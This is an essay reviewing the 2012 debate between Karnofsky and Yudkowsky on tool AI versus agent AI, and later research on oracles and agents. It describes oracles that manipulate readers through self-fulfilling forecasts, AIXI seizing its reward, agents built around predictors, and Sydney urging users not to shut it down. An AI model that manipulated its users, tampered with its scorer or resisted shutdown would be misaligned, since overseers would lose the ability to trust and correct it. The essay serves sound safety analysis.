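# Yudkowsky's 2012 "Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'"

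## What did Karnofsky propose, and why did it challenge the Singularity Institute?

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that programmers could build a very capable artificial intelligence as a tool. Such a system would work out a plan and show it to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, but leave the person to carry it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a research charity, answered in June in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He held that a planner powerful enough to matter poses most of the same design problems whether it acts on its plans or only suggests them.

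Karnofsky approached the subject as a charity evaluator. He and Elie Hassenfeld had worked at a hedge fund before founding GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities do the most good with a donation. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and had written the Sequences, a very long series of essays on reasoning. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but the two men had had no dealings with each other.

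Some of GiveWell's followers wanted to know whether to give to the Institute. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that he did not see the Institute as a strong opportunity for donors. Supporters often told him that even a tiny chance of preventing human extinction would justify a gift. He replied in the comments that he had no sense of how likely the Institute was to succeed, and that multiplying a huge benefit by a probability he could not estimate was no basis for giving money.

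Karnofsky continued to look into the Institute. His notes from interviewing its staff (Karnofsky 2011) begin with a project only distantly related to AI, in which a panel of experts would make sense of the research on topics such as diet. GiveWell then started GiveWell Labs, a programme open to any cause, including the Institute's. In his May 2012 post, Karnofsky did not recommend the Institute. He objected partly on organizational grounds, citing its few impressive endorsements and a theft of $118,803, against a budget of $541,080 for the year. But he gave at least as much space to the Institute's ideas, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply if the Institute authorized them.

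### The Institute's case and three objections

Karnofsky summarized the Institute's argument in his own words. Someone might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, in the next 20 to 100 years. It would probably have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and it would try to make that number as high as possible. People would not be able to stop it. Everything would then depend on whether its utility function fit what humans want, and most possible functions would not, because the things people value are a tiny part of what could exist. The Institute used the term Friendly AI for both a system whose goals fit what humans want and the research needed to build one.

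Karnofsky doubted that such research could provide much safety. He imagined a team that designs what it believes to be a Friendly utility function, has 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the argument, and switches the system on. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. He compared the problem to cryptography, citing a comment by the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai that cryptographers, after decades of work, still publish security proofs that contain errors or prove the wrong thing. Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for his figure. His intuition was that complex plans fail without feedback, and this plan allowed no trial run.

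He also thought the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to AGI. If specialized programs kept improving instead, he expected them to transform the study of AI before any AGI existed and make theories from 2012 useless. He saw a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up meaningless or irrelevant.

Had he stopped there, the Institute would have looked merely ineffective. The remaining objection was more damaging. Karnofsky believed that tools were safer than agents, even agents built with the best Friendliness theory anyone could reasonably hope for, and that the Institute ignored tools while encouraging people to build agents. If so, whatever influence it had would raise the risk of human extinction. (He thought it likelier to have no influence at all.)

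### Tools and agents

Karnofsky defined a tool and an agent by two instructions each. Both first calculate, from the data D, which action A would maximize some parameter P. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including what A is, its likely intermediate outcomes, and which other actions would give P a high value.

In Google Maps, D is the map and the traffic data, A is a route, and P is something like a short journey. The software scores several routes and displays the best. A driver who dislikes that route can ignore it or change the settings to get another. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software worked this way or could be made to. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television, but it could just as well display a list of candidate answers with their scores.

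Once a programmer has written the calculation as a separate piece of code, they can choose what the program does with the result. Karnofsky thought, though without high confidence, that this would also hold for an AGI, because intelligence seemed to him to consist of listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. He also argued that the Institute's own programme assumed designers with enough control over an AGI to write its utility function by hand, and that the same designers should be able to replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report. Some routes to AGI, such as copying a human brain without understanding it, might rule out a tool mode, but most of those would also rule out Friendliness theory. This argument is hard to answer as an objection to the Institute's plans in 2012, but it is much weaker when applied to systems that nobody designs line by line.

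Karnofsky's argument that a tool would not deceive anyone rests on the same two steps. A route planner scores routes, not how the driver responds to its display, so nothing in the program favours a misleading display. It can misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery, and he thought it was a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything.

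Much depends on what counts as an action. If the program scores things the user might do, such as turning left, the display is a by-product. But if it scores its own possible outputs by what happens after a person reads them, it chooses words for their effects, and a misleading summary could score highest. A reader raised this in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion, and concluded that this second kind of system would be a full agent. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a thread about the 2012 post, another reader asked whether the predicting part of a tool would predict the results of the user's actions or of its own outputs. Karnofsky's wording suggests the first, which is harmless, but his conclusion holds only if the designers manage to build that kind of tool.

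### Tools and oracles

The Institute's circle already called an AI that only answers questions an "oracle", but Karnofsky insisted that a tool was different because it had no goals to contain or perfect. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was an agent with dangerous goals that people hoped to keep in a box. He also knew of a version with a utility function designed to make it answer helpfully, but he expected that function to be about as hard to write as a Friendly one.

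Several readers thought Karnofsky had misunderstood the literature. One, in the thread on the tool objection, cited writing from 2007 onwards to show that "oracle" was the standard term for an AI with the goal of answering questions, and that Karnofsky had confused this with the boxed agent. Another replied that this hardly mattered, since he was proposing a system unlike either. A third doubted that this was a separate kind of system, arguing that a program that solves a single kind of problem by a known method is ordinary narrow AI, while a program that solves problems in general must have the goal of finding the best answer, which makes it an oracle.

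This quarrel was partly about words. The 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. A tool fits that definition, and Karnofsky had called his design a form of oracle a year earlier. The substantive disagreement was over whether a system can search well for answers without having goals. Yudkowsky had written in an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it failed to account for existing software, which searches and scores without any overall aim.

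Karnofsky had a stronger case that the Institute had neglected the idea of tool AI. The papers that supporters sent him assumed that an AGI would be an agent, and one of them, by Steve Omohundro, included goals in its definition of AI. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft of the post and told Karnofsky that some of his complaints were correct and that others were incorrect but had not been answered clearly in writing. Muehlhauser put the complaint about tools in the second group.

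### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky had worked out the idea in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Institute. They agreed to publish their whole conversation, which began with a phone call on 10 May and continued by email until 24 June (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call. When Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei said that there might be no bomb, or that the steps meant to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could forecast the results of different actions could not simply report its forecasts.

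Tallinn first worried that a powerful system might take over resources to compute its answer. Karnofsky replied that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting their own code. If researchers came to understand prediction equally well, they could write a superhuman forecaster that took in data, printed results and did nothing else. Tallinn had not considered that case, but he sent an objection to it the next day.

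He wrote that someone could connect the forecaster to a trivial "master" program, a loop that repeatedly queries it for the best next step towards a measurable goal and carries out that step. In his example, the loop requests the packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Together they would form a powerful optimizer, a system that searches for whatever scores highest and brings it about, even though the forecaster alone has no goal and the loop alone has no intelligence. A bug could connect them as easily as a malicious person could. The loop could also request improvements to the forecaster's code and install them.

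Karnofsky agreed that the forecaster would be "an enormously dangerous entity". He worried less about a runaway loop than about a person using the forecaster to gain control of the world, and he did not think research on Friendliness would make much difference to that risk. When Tallinn later asked whether adding the loop would be trivial, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." His answer left the engineering objection standing, so his defence of tools depended on how people would behave. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone hooks the car up to it, which he considered neither easy nor tempting for a reasonable person. He expected the system to be dangerous with a greedy or malicious user, but safe with a well-meaning user who let other people impose checks.

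His fullest definition is an outline of a program, in an email of 18 May. In mathematical shorthand, its core is:

best action = the action *a* for which U(f(*a*, D)) is highest

The program builds U, a scoring rule, from what the user asks for, then goes through a fixed list of actions. For each action, f predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data D, U scores that outcome, and the program keeps the action with the best score so far. It then reports the best-scoring action, with forecasts for different times and different assumptions, and stops. A tool in this sense contains a utility function, but Karnofsky denied in 2012 that such a function drives the program as a whole, including the part that communicates with the user.

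Karnofsky thought that only f would need to exceed the abilities of existing people and computers, and he pictured it as the human method of prediction running on better hardware. Tallinn agreed that f was the difficult part and called it a rug with all the potential problems underneath it. He argued that a predictor that good would be an AGI in its own right, and that nobody had shown it could run without side effects. Karnofsky considered f a calculation like any other. People estimate what an action would do without performing it, and he did not see how a formula could interfere with the world. Yudkowsky later criticized the same outline, beginning with its search through every possible action.

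Tallinn and Karnofsky never settled the matter. Tallinn put the chance at below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent, that the first AGI would take this form, have no side effects and never help to create another kind of AGI. He understood Karnofsky to put it above 99 per cent. Karnofsky called that close enough to his view, and added that he thought it even more likely that narrow AI would make the Institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. He thought he and Tallinn differed less over computer science than over how to handle uncertainty and how people would use such a system.

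### Self-improvement, data collection and the race for power

By 2012 Karnofsky had often heard three replies, and he answered them in advance. One was that AGI would come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that any such program would be an agent. Many people expected this, but Karnofsky accepted neither claim. He argued that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. He also thought that software able to improve its own general intelligence would already be powerful enough to do everything its owners wanted from a tool. He had argued in his emails with Tallinn that evolution shaped human prediction over millions of years of trial and error, and that a machine without that experience might have trouble improving on it. Tallinn had answered that evolution worked under severe constraints and was not optimizing for good reasoning,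 so easy gains probably remained, and that any team short of programmers would be glad to use an early AGI as one.

Some critics argued that a tool would have to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that his definition treats the data set D as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can explain what it proposes to collect and why. He was willing to let people skip some of these reviews once experience had shown that the proposals were sound. In a comment on Yudkowsky's reply, he took the same approach to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximizing agent. The program would print its best policy by a fixed routine. People would question it and adjust the scoring rule until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. After enough good results, more automation might follow. Tool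 mode was therefore partly a way to test a system that might later act with less supervision.

The remaining concern was that people might build agents simply to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would also skip Friendliness theory, because it would slow them down, and that security measures were needed to stop such people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the claim that the Institute's research was the solution, but it gives no reason to think that tools would win the race. Tallinn had told him in 2011 that competing groups would be under enormous pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky had agreed, but thought this pressure was irrelevant because the first unscrupulous owner of such a system would probably win outright. He still expected tools to be the default form of AGI, though he later changed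 his mind about that.

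## What did Yudkowsky argue, and do his arguments hold?

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky mainly addressed the objection about tools, and he made four points. First, building a safe planning oracle, his term for tool AI, would take much the same insights and team as building a safe agent. Second, tool AI sounds harmless when described in English, but its dangers become clear when someone tries to write it as mathematics. Third, tool AI was not so obvious a solution that the Institute had been negligent in not discussing it. Fourth, comparing designs like these takes skill, and he wanted full-time specialists to do it.

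Yudkowsky left open whether a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design, and he did not claim that any particular failure was certain. He also did not say that every tool is secretly an agent, though one commenter accused him of it.

Yudkowsky had gone further in 2008. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he argued that a question-answering machine needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn, improve its own code and pick a good answer out of a vast number of possible ones. A program that reliably finds such answers is doing powerful optimization, whatever people call it. He accepted that someone could build an oracle, but he thought that making it only answer questions, in the way its programmers meant, was itself a large Friendly AI problem. The weak step is the one from optimization to goals, since a chess program also picks good moves out of a vast number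 of possible ones and has no aims beyond the board. The 2012 argument does not need that step, because it depends on what a program scores and how it searches, whether or not anyone calls the program an agent.

### Four unexplained components

Karnofsky had sent Tallinn an outline of a program. Yudkowsky identified four components in it that Karnofsky had named without saying how they work: components for understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, searching for plans and explaining those plans. An agent would also need at least the first three. Yudkowsky compared Karnofsky's view to supposing that someone who uses machine learning to sell oranges could not use it to sell bananas.

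Karnofsky had pictured the part of the AI that makes predictions as using the same method people use, but on better hardware. Yudkowsky doubted that people have a single such method. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, which nobody can solve in 20 moves by intuition. Computer scientists needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to produce a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. He concluded that a planner able to beat humanity's best solutions would have to do original research and write its own code.

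Later work weakens the example. Takano (2021), in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, trained a neural network on random scrambles of a solved cube. The network learns to guess the last move of a scramble, and undoing the guessed moves one at a time gives a near-optimal solution. The network does no research and writes no code. But Takano had to invent the method, and a general planner would face many problems for which nobody had invented one. One reader of the reply thought the point to stress was that a system that develops ideas and writes programs to test them is more effective and potentially riskier than one that runs a fixed search.

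### How the search shapes the answer

Karnofsky's program checks every possible action, which no practical planner can do. Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky said that he would start with A* search, a standard way to find routes. A* keeps a list of the places it has reached and continues from the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the cost of getting there and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, A* finds the cheapest route. Weighted A* usually saves time by multiplying the estimate by a weight W greater than 1:

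f = g + W × h

The search now favours places that look close to the destination. It guarantees only that the route is at most W times as long as the best one, again provided that h never overestimates. With a weight of 1.5 and a best route of length 100, the program may return any route of length up to 150.

Suppose two search programs get the same instruction, to find a driver a fast route across a river. The bridge takes 40 minutes to reach and the rest of that route takes 60, which both programs estimate correctly. The tunnel takes 80 minutes to reach and the rest takes 40, but both programs estimate 25. The first program, ordinary A*, adds the time to reach each crossing to the estimate for the rest. It gets 100 for the bridge and 105 for the tunnel, so it continues from the bridge and returns the 100-minute route. The second program multiplies the estimates by 1.5 before adding them,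 and gets 130 for the bridge and 117.5 for the tunnel. It continues from the tunnel, completes a 120-minute route and stops, because 120 is less than 130.

Researchers widely believe that weighted A*'s solutions are usually much better than its guarantee, and experiments on 568 problems in *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (2019) support this. The guarantee may not hold if the search overestimates the remaining distance. DeepCubeA, a Rubik's Cube solver, combines weighted A* with a learned estimate that is sometimes too high, and *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) reports that DeepCubeA's solutions are systematically longer than necessary.

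A slightly longer drive harms nobody, but if a city asks for a plan to reduce traffic deaths, two plans with similar scores could differ in ways that the scoring rule leaves out, and the search method would determine which one the city sees. Yudkowsky is right that an answer reflects both the scoring rule and the kinds of answers the program can easily generate. But this is equally true of agents, and a person who reviews a tool's plan at least has a chance to reject it. The argument is therefore better evidence that tools and agents share design problems than that tools are dangerous.

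### Scoring an answer by its effect on the reader

Review helps only if people understand what they are reviewing. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could have justified a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning oracle might print a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reading it that the protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky expected that after a dozen such answers somebody would propose adding a term to the scoring rule that required plans to be understandable. But whether a plan is understandable depends on what happens in the reader's mind, so the program would then be selecting its words for their effect on a person.

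Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient believes this and commits suicide, which makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the program instead scores answers by how good the outcome is, it will choose a false statement whenever believing it leads to a better result. If it scores them by the user's happiness, it may do best by persuading the user to take drugs.

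A program that follows Karnofsky's outline avoids all this as long as it scores only what the user might do and displays the result by a fixed routine. Yudkowsky showed why designers would be tempted to change such a program and what could go wrong if they did, but he did not show that the unchanged program would manipulate anyone.

The same problem can arise without a plan. For example, an oracle might have to announce whether a bank will fail, and savers would withdraw their money if they read that it will.

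| What savers read | Chance that the bank fails | Chance that the announcement is right |
|---|---|---|
| "It will fail" | 97% | 97% |
| "It will survive" | 8% | 92% |
| Nothing | 10% | – |

If the designers score the oracle on accuracy, its best option is to announce that the bank will fail. That announcement is very likely to be true, because it ruins a bank that would probably have survived otherwise. This can happen even if the oracle has no goals concerning the bank.

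Asking for a probability does not solve this. Forecasters are normally scored with a "proper" rule, under which they expect the best score by reporting what they believe, but such rules assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that without this assumption the highest-scoring forecast is generally not an honest one. They give a formula for how the chance of a bank run depends on the forecast a newspaper prints, and under it forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are each accurate once printed. Under the quadratic score, a common proper rule, the forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent each score 0.82 on average. A forecast of 100 per cent scores 0.892, more than any other, but it is both inaccurate and harmful, because printing it makes the chance of a run 94.6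 per cent.

Better scoring rules help in simple cases. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructed rules that remove the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no outcomes, in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the forecast with the highest expected score as close as desired to an honest one when there are two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence. They also proved this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

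### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to score only the forecasts that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic scorer waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read its answer. In symbols, the reward is

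R = E × S

where S is the accuracy score, and E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it.

In the bank example, only the last row of the table now matters. When nobody reads the prediction, the bank survives 90 per cent of the time, so announcing survival earns the reward nine times as often as announcing failure. The oracle therefore announces survival, and when savers read this, the bank fails only 8 per cent of the time. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed an oracle of unlimited intelligence that would manipulate people if that increased its reward. Under their scheme, manipulation does not increase the reward, provided that the oracle pursues only this reward and cannot tamper with the scorer.

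The scheme removes the oracle's reward for influencing people, but its published answers still influence them. If the bank had a 60 per cent chance of failing when nobody read the forecast, the oracle would predict failure, and publishing that prediction would raise the chance to 97 per cent. The answers can also be wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast earned 7.8 if investors read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

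This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can then prevent from coming true. It also describes a variant in which the answers are hidden only in the program's model, not in reality.

The scheme fits tool AI less well, because a tool has to recommend actions and the automatic scorer can score only what actually happens. To learn whether a medical treatment works, people must sometimes test it without seeing the oracle's answer. Testing a dangerous plan that way would defeat the purpose of reviewing it first. People also cannot put the same question to a second oracle when the first answer stays hidden, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

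Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This makes it hard for the oracle to hide a dangerous message in its answer, but it would not save the bank, since "fail" and "survive" would both be on the list.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its forecast, because a person who reads the answer is not in the world it describes. But a forecast that allows for its own publication may have several correct values. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each be correct if announced. An oracle that picks one is making a decision about her company. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities that a mathematical rule fixes in advance. The oracle then has no choice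 to make, but the founder gets a less definite answer.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed body of data and never rewarding it for the effects of its answers. When several forecasts would each come true if issued, separate code, rather than the predictor, selects one by explicit rules that people can audit. They prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about how rare such predictors are and how training works. Their design is the closest recent counterpart to Karnofsky's forecaster, and it supports his view that prediction and action can be separated. The proof does not cover misuse or agents that people build around the predictor, which were the dangers Karnofsky and Tallinn had discussed in 2011.

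### The exchange about AIXI

Yudkowsky challenged anyone to specify a safe oracle precisely, and promised to show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. He credited Marcus Hutter with defining AIXI precisely enough to see, after talking to the Institute's staff, that it would kill its users and seize control of its reward. In the comments, Karnofsky used AIXI as a test case.

In Karnofsky's procedure, the program would compute its best policy and print it. People would then ask about the policy's effects and revise the scoring rule. Karnofsky claimed this was better than developing a theory of Friendliness before anyone had a working AGI, because designers could learn from experiments.

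Yudkowsky replied that even the first step fails. AIXI predicts its own future inputs, such as the signals from a camera, by combining an enormous number of programs. Its designers can tell it to maximize any function of those inputs, but not a feature of the outside world. He described a much simpler version of the problem, set in Life, a simulated grid of cells where patterns called gliders travel across the grid. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knew how to specify a system that would aim to make gliders without being told beforehand what its world consists of.

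Printing the policy would not help either. The programs inside AIXI might represent the world as atoms, quantum fields or something no person would recognize, and its plans are just sequences of outputs. Yudkowsky thought it conceivable, though hard, to build a different oracle whose reasoning people could read.

He also objected to the question about effects. Every action has countless effects, so a useful answer has to select the ones people care about. Suppose a plan frees up storage space by overwriting everyone's music. A program that doesn't represent music as valuable may leave this out of its summary. Choosing what to report therefore takes some of the knowledge of human values that the tool was supposed to make unnecessary. This objection damages Karnofsky's procedure the most, because it applies to any tool with a broad task.

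Karnofsky answered that he was using AIXI only because it was precise, and that ordinary software overcomes such difficulties all the time. Google Maps has limited inputs and does not think as he does, yet its display lets him understand its predictions. Programmers build such interfaces, examine the results and improve the program, and he saw no reason why AGI should be different. But Google Maps can display roads because people gave it a map of roads. The dispute was about systems that build their own models of the world, so the comparison gives his argument little support.

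Yudkowsky conceded that AIXI's problems are not universal. The algorithm that won the million-dollar Netflix Prize for predicting which films people would like blended many different algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to learn why it made a given recommendation. Karnofsky's intuition was that its developers had good interfaces for this and had used them to improve it. Neither man produced evidence about how the developers worked, so the example doesn't show who was right. Yudkowsky still planned to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, and guessed that this might be 30 per cent of the total trouble.

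Karnofsky asked for cases where software developers had to prove a program safe before running it. One reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. Another pointed out that encryption can fail even after its proof has been checked a hundred times, for instance because an attacker measures how long the computation takes. Proof and testing catch different errors, which is a reason to use both.

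### Does tool AI need the same specialists?

Yudkowsky's case for shared expertise is largely convincing. The later work on oracles is about incentives, human values and the effects of a system's outputs, and Armstrong was affiliated with MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute. But the overlap is incomplete. Yudkowsky wrote that he would emphasize the mathematics of self-modification less if he knew that nobody would build a self-modifying system. The need for specialists also does not show that the Institute was the best place to employ them.

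Yudkowsky's defence against the charge that the Institute had neglected tool AI is weaker. He listed well-known thinkers, among them John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who had not seen tool AI as the obvious solution, and added that most software does not work by making suggestions. A commenter replied that Karnofsky had asked the Institute to study tools as a possibly safer kind of AI, just as it studied Friendly AI. Few researchers had thought of Friendly AI either, so by the same test the Institute should have ignored that too. This is a fair objection to this part of the reply, though Karnofsky had gone beyond asking for study and claimed that tools were safer and that the Institute might be increasing the danger.

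The commenter also complained that Yudkowsky had found no danger in the real Google Maps and had considered only the most powerful tools. Others answered that the debate was about AGI. They were right for Yudkowsky's purposes, but that means his warnings do not automatically apply to every useful planner.

In July, Muehlhauser (2012) repeated in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that both designs need the same experts and that tools have hidden dangers. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not simply said that building tools would make everyone safe. He wrote that if six careful teams built tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. He accepted that a Friendly AI team might well use tool AI in its research if it found a safe way to do so. In his view, such a team was not committed to one design, and part of its job was to work out which research would still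 matter as AI developed.

Karnofsky was not persuaded. He still thought that designing a provably safe scoring rule without experiments was more dangerous than ordinary software development, and that even if tools turned out to be no safer, there might be other approaches the Institute had not considered. Muehlhauser answered that considering them was the specialists' job. But Karnofsky thought a broader mission raised the standard the Institute had to meet. Donors have much less to judge a group by when it promises to work on whatever reduces the risk than when it has a narrow task and they can check whether it produced what it promised.

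## Has AI been built as tools or as agents?

In his May 2012 post, Karnofsky made a forecast as well as a proposal. He wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", because programmers could easily run every application he knew of as a tool. But the forecast could be wrong even if he was right about how software works, because developers who can separate planning from acting may still choose to combine them.

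In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky responded with examples of software that acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory without a user approving the change. A car adjusts its fuel mix and applies stability control automatically. Factories aren't run by giving workers bracelets with blinking lights that suggest how to move. High-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky thought people overlook such programs because they notice only the small part of software that communicates with them. In his view, programmers weigh the drawbacks of human advice against its benefits and usually leave the human out. The exceptions he knew of were mostly tasks that required something people could do but AI could not yet do. With some theorem-provers, for example, a mathematician suggests a route to a proof and the program follows it.

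These examples refute the idea that most software makes suggestions. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because a fuel controller picks from a narrow range of settings that engineers have tested, and a general planner would not. Still, the same trade-off applies to both, which implies that people will stop taking part in a task once their advice is no longer worth the wait.

### Gwern's case for agents

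In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools because they would be worth more to their owners and more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a person takes a share h of the total time, and everything else becomes k times faster, then

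speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

The speed-up can never exceed 1/h, however large k becomes. In Gwern's example, a trading program's human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, so the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

The pressure to remove the person also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a program and its reviewer each spend an hour on a job. Skipping the review would halve the total time. If the program becomes ten times faster, it needs 6 minutes while the reviewer still needs 60, so skipping the review would cut the total from 66 minutes to 6. A firm may then accept a program that is worse in other respects.

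Reviewers can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves the programs suggested. Gwern wrote that from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and that people now mainly prepare the programs' openings. He accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow this process in other fields, but expected the pressure to remain.

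The less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that an agent can choose what to look at next, while a tool learns from whatever data people give it. Suppose a program has to find the melting point of a material, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. It will need a thousand or more tests if the temperatures are random, but only 10 if it can choose to test the middle of the remaining range each time. Gwern cited theoretical results of this kind, along with DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. That made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that human players had never reached.

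Gwern extended the point to almost every decision in machine learning, such as which parts of an input a network focuses on, how long it computes, which examples it trains on and how its designers arrange its layers. This stretches the word "agent" a long way, because a network that focuses on one part of a photograph affects nothing outside its own calculation. Karnofsky's tool could do the same and then display its answer. The argument counts against tools only where learning requires many quick actions in the world, as when a robot learns to grip by trial and error. Karnofsky would have let a tool propose experiments for people to approve, but a robot that needs thousands of attempts cannot wait for someone to approve each one.

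Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof that the best agent, given enough data to learn when acting is pointless, must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. This is true of ideal systems, but a company with a fixed budget could still get more from a tool. Gwern conceded that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power. He also called reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of what it does, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

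In a 2021 comment, Gwern wrote that the forecast had proved correct. American officials had promised that people would always authorize drone strikes, and the Defense Department had since retreated to principles such as keeping decisions traceable. He now put more emphasis on language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text but could still imitate agents. He had come to think that agency is hard to keep out of a capable system, even when nobody deliberately builds it in.

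### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky had abandoned his forecast by then. He summarized his reasons in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and gave them in full in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a document for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization he helped lead.

Much of Karnofsky's confidence in 2012 rested on a guess about experts. Few computer scientists endorsed the Singularity Institute, and he supposed they had a good argument against it that they had not bothered to write down. He thought this argument was most likely the distinction between tools and agents, especially since friends in technical jobs found it intuitive. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he began to think their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious.

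In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the Institute, but more carefully. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it drew much praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use anything like his tool argument against the book. Reports from a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico finally convinced him that experts had no hidden rebuttal.

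Of his reasons, only the technical ones were evidence about which kind of AI developers would build. As he learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and about reinforcement learning, he came to think that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both methods also made it very hard to see how a program reached its result, and his 2012 proposal had depended on a display that people could understand. He had known about both possibilities in 2012 but had felt they were unlikely. In 2016 he wrote that the tool approach still had potential, but that he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

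### The 2023 reassessments

For a few years, the most impressive AI systems looked more like tools than Karnofsky had come to expect. Chatbots in early 2023 answered a question and then stopped. That April, West asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, who had been right (*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, 2023).

JP Addison thought that both sides had been fairly wrong. A single system could do far more kinds of work than the tool camp would have predicted, yet it showed very little initiative. Addison found this surprising in a program that could pass a law school entrance test. Testers had to coax GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, into taking steps that seemed well within its ability. After rereading Karnofsky, Addison added that Karnofsky seemed to have predicted the world of 2023 with his narrow claim that a capable AI need not be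 an agent. Another member, Habryka, objected that these models predict what people write, and people are agents. He pointed to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had tried to talk users out of shutting it down.

Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed with Addison about where AI was going. He wrote that developers were on course to build agents much like those the Institute had feared, and that it would take coordination to stop them. He said he would be proven wrong if, in five years, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to keep learning while in use. This would count only if it was not the result of people agreeing to slow down.

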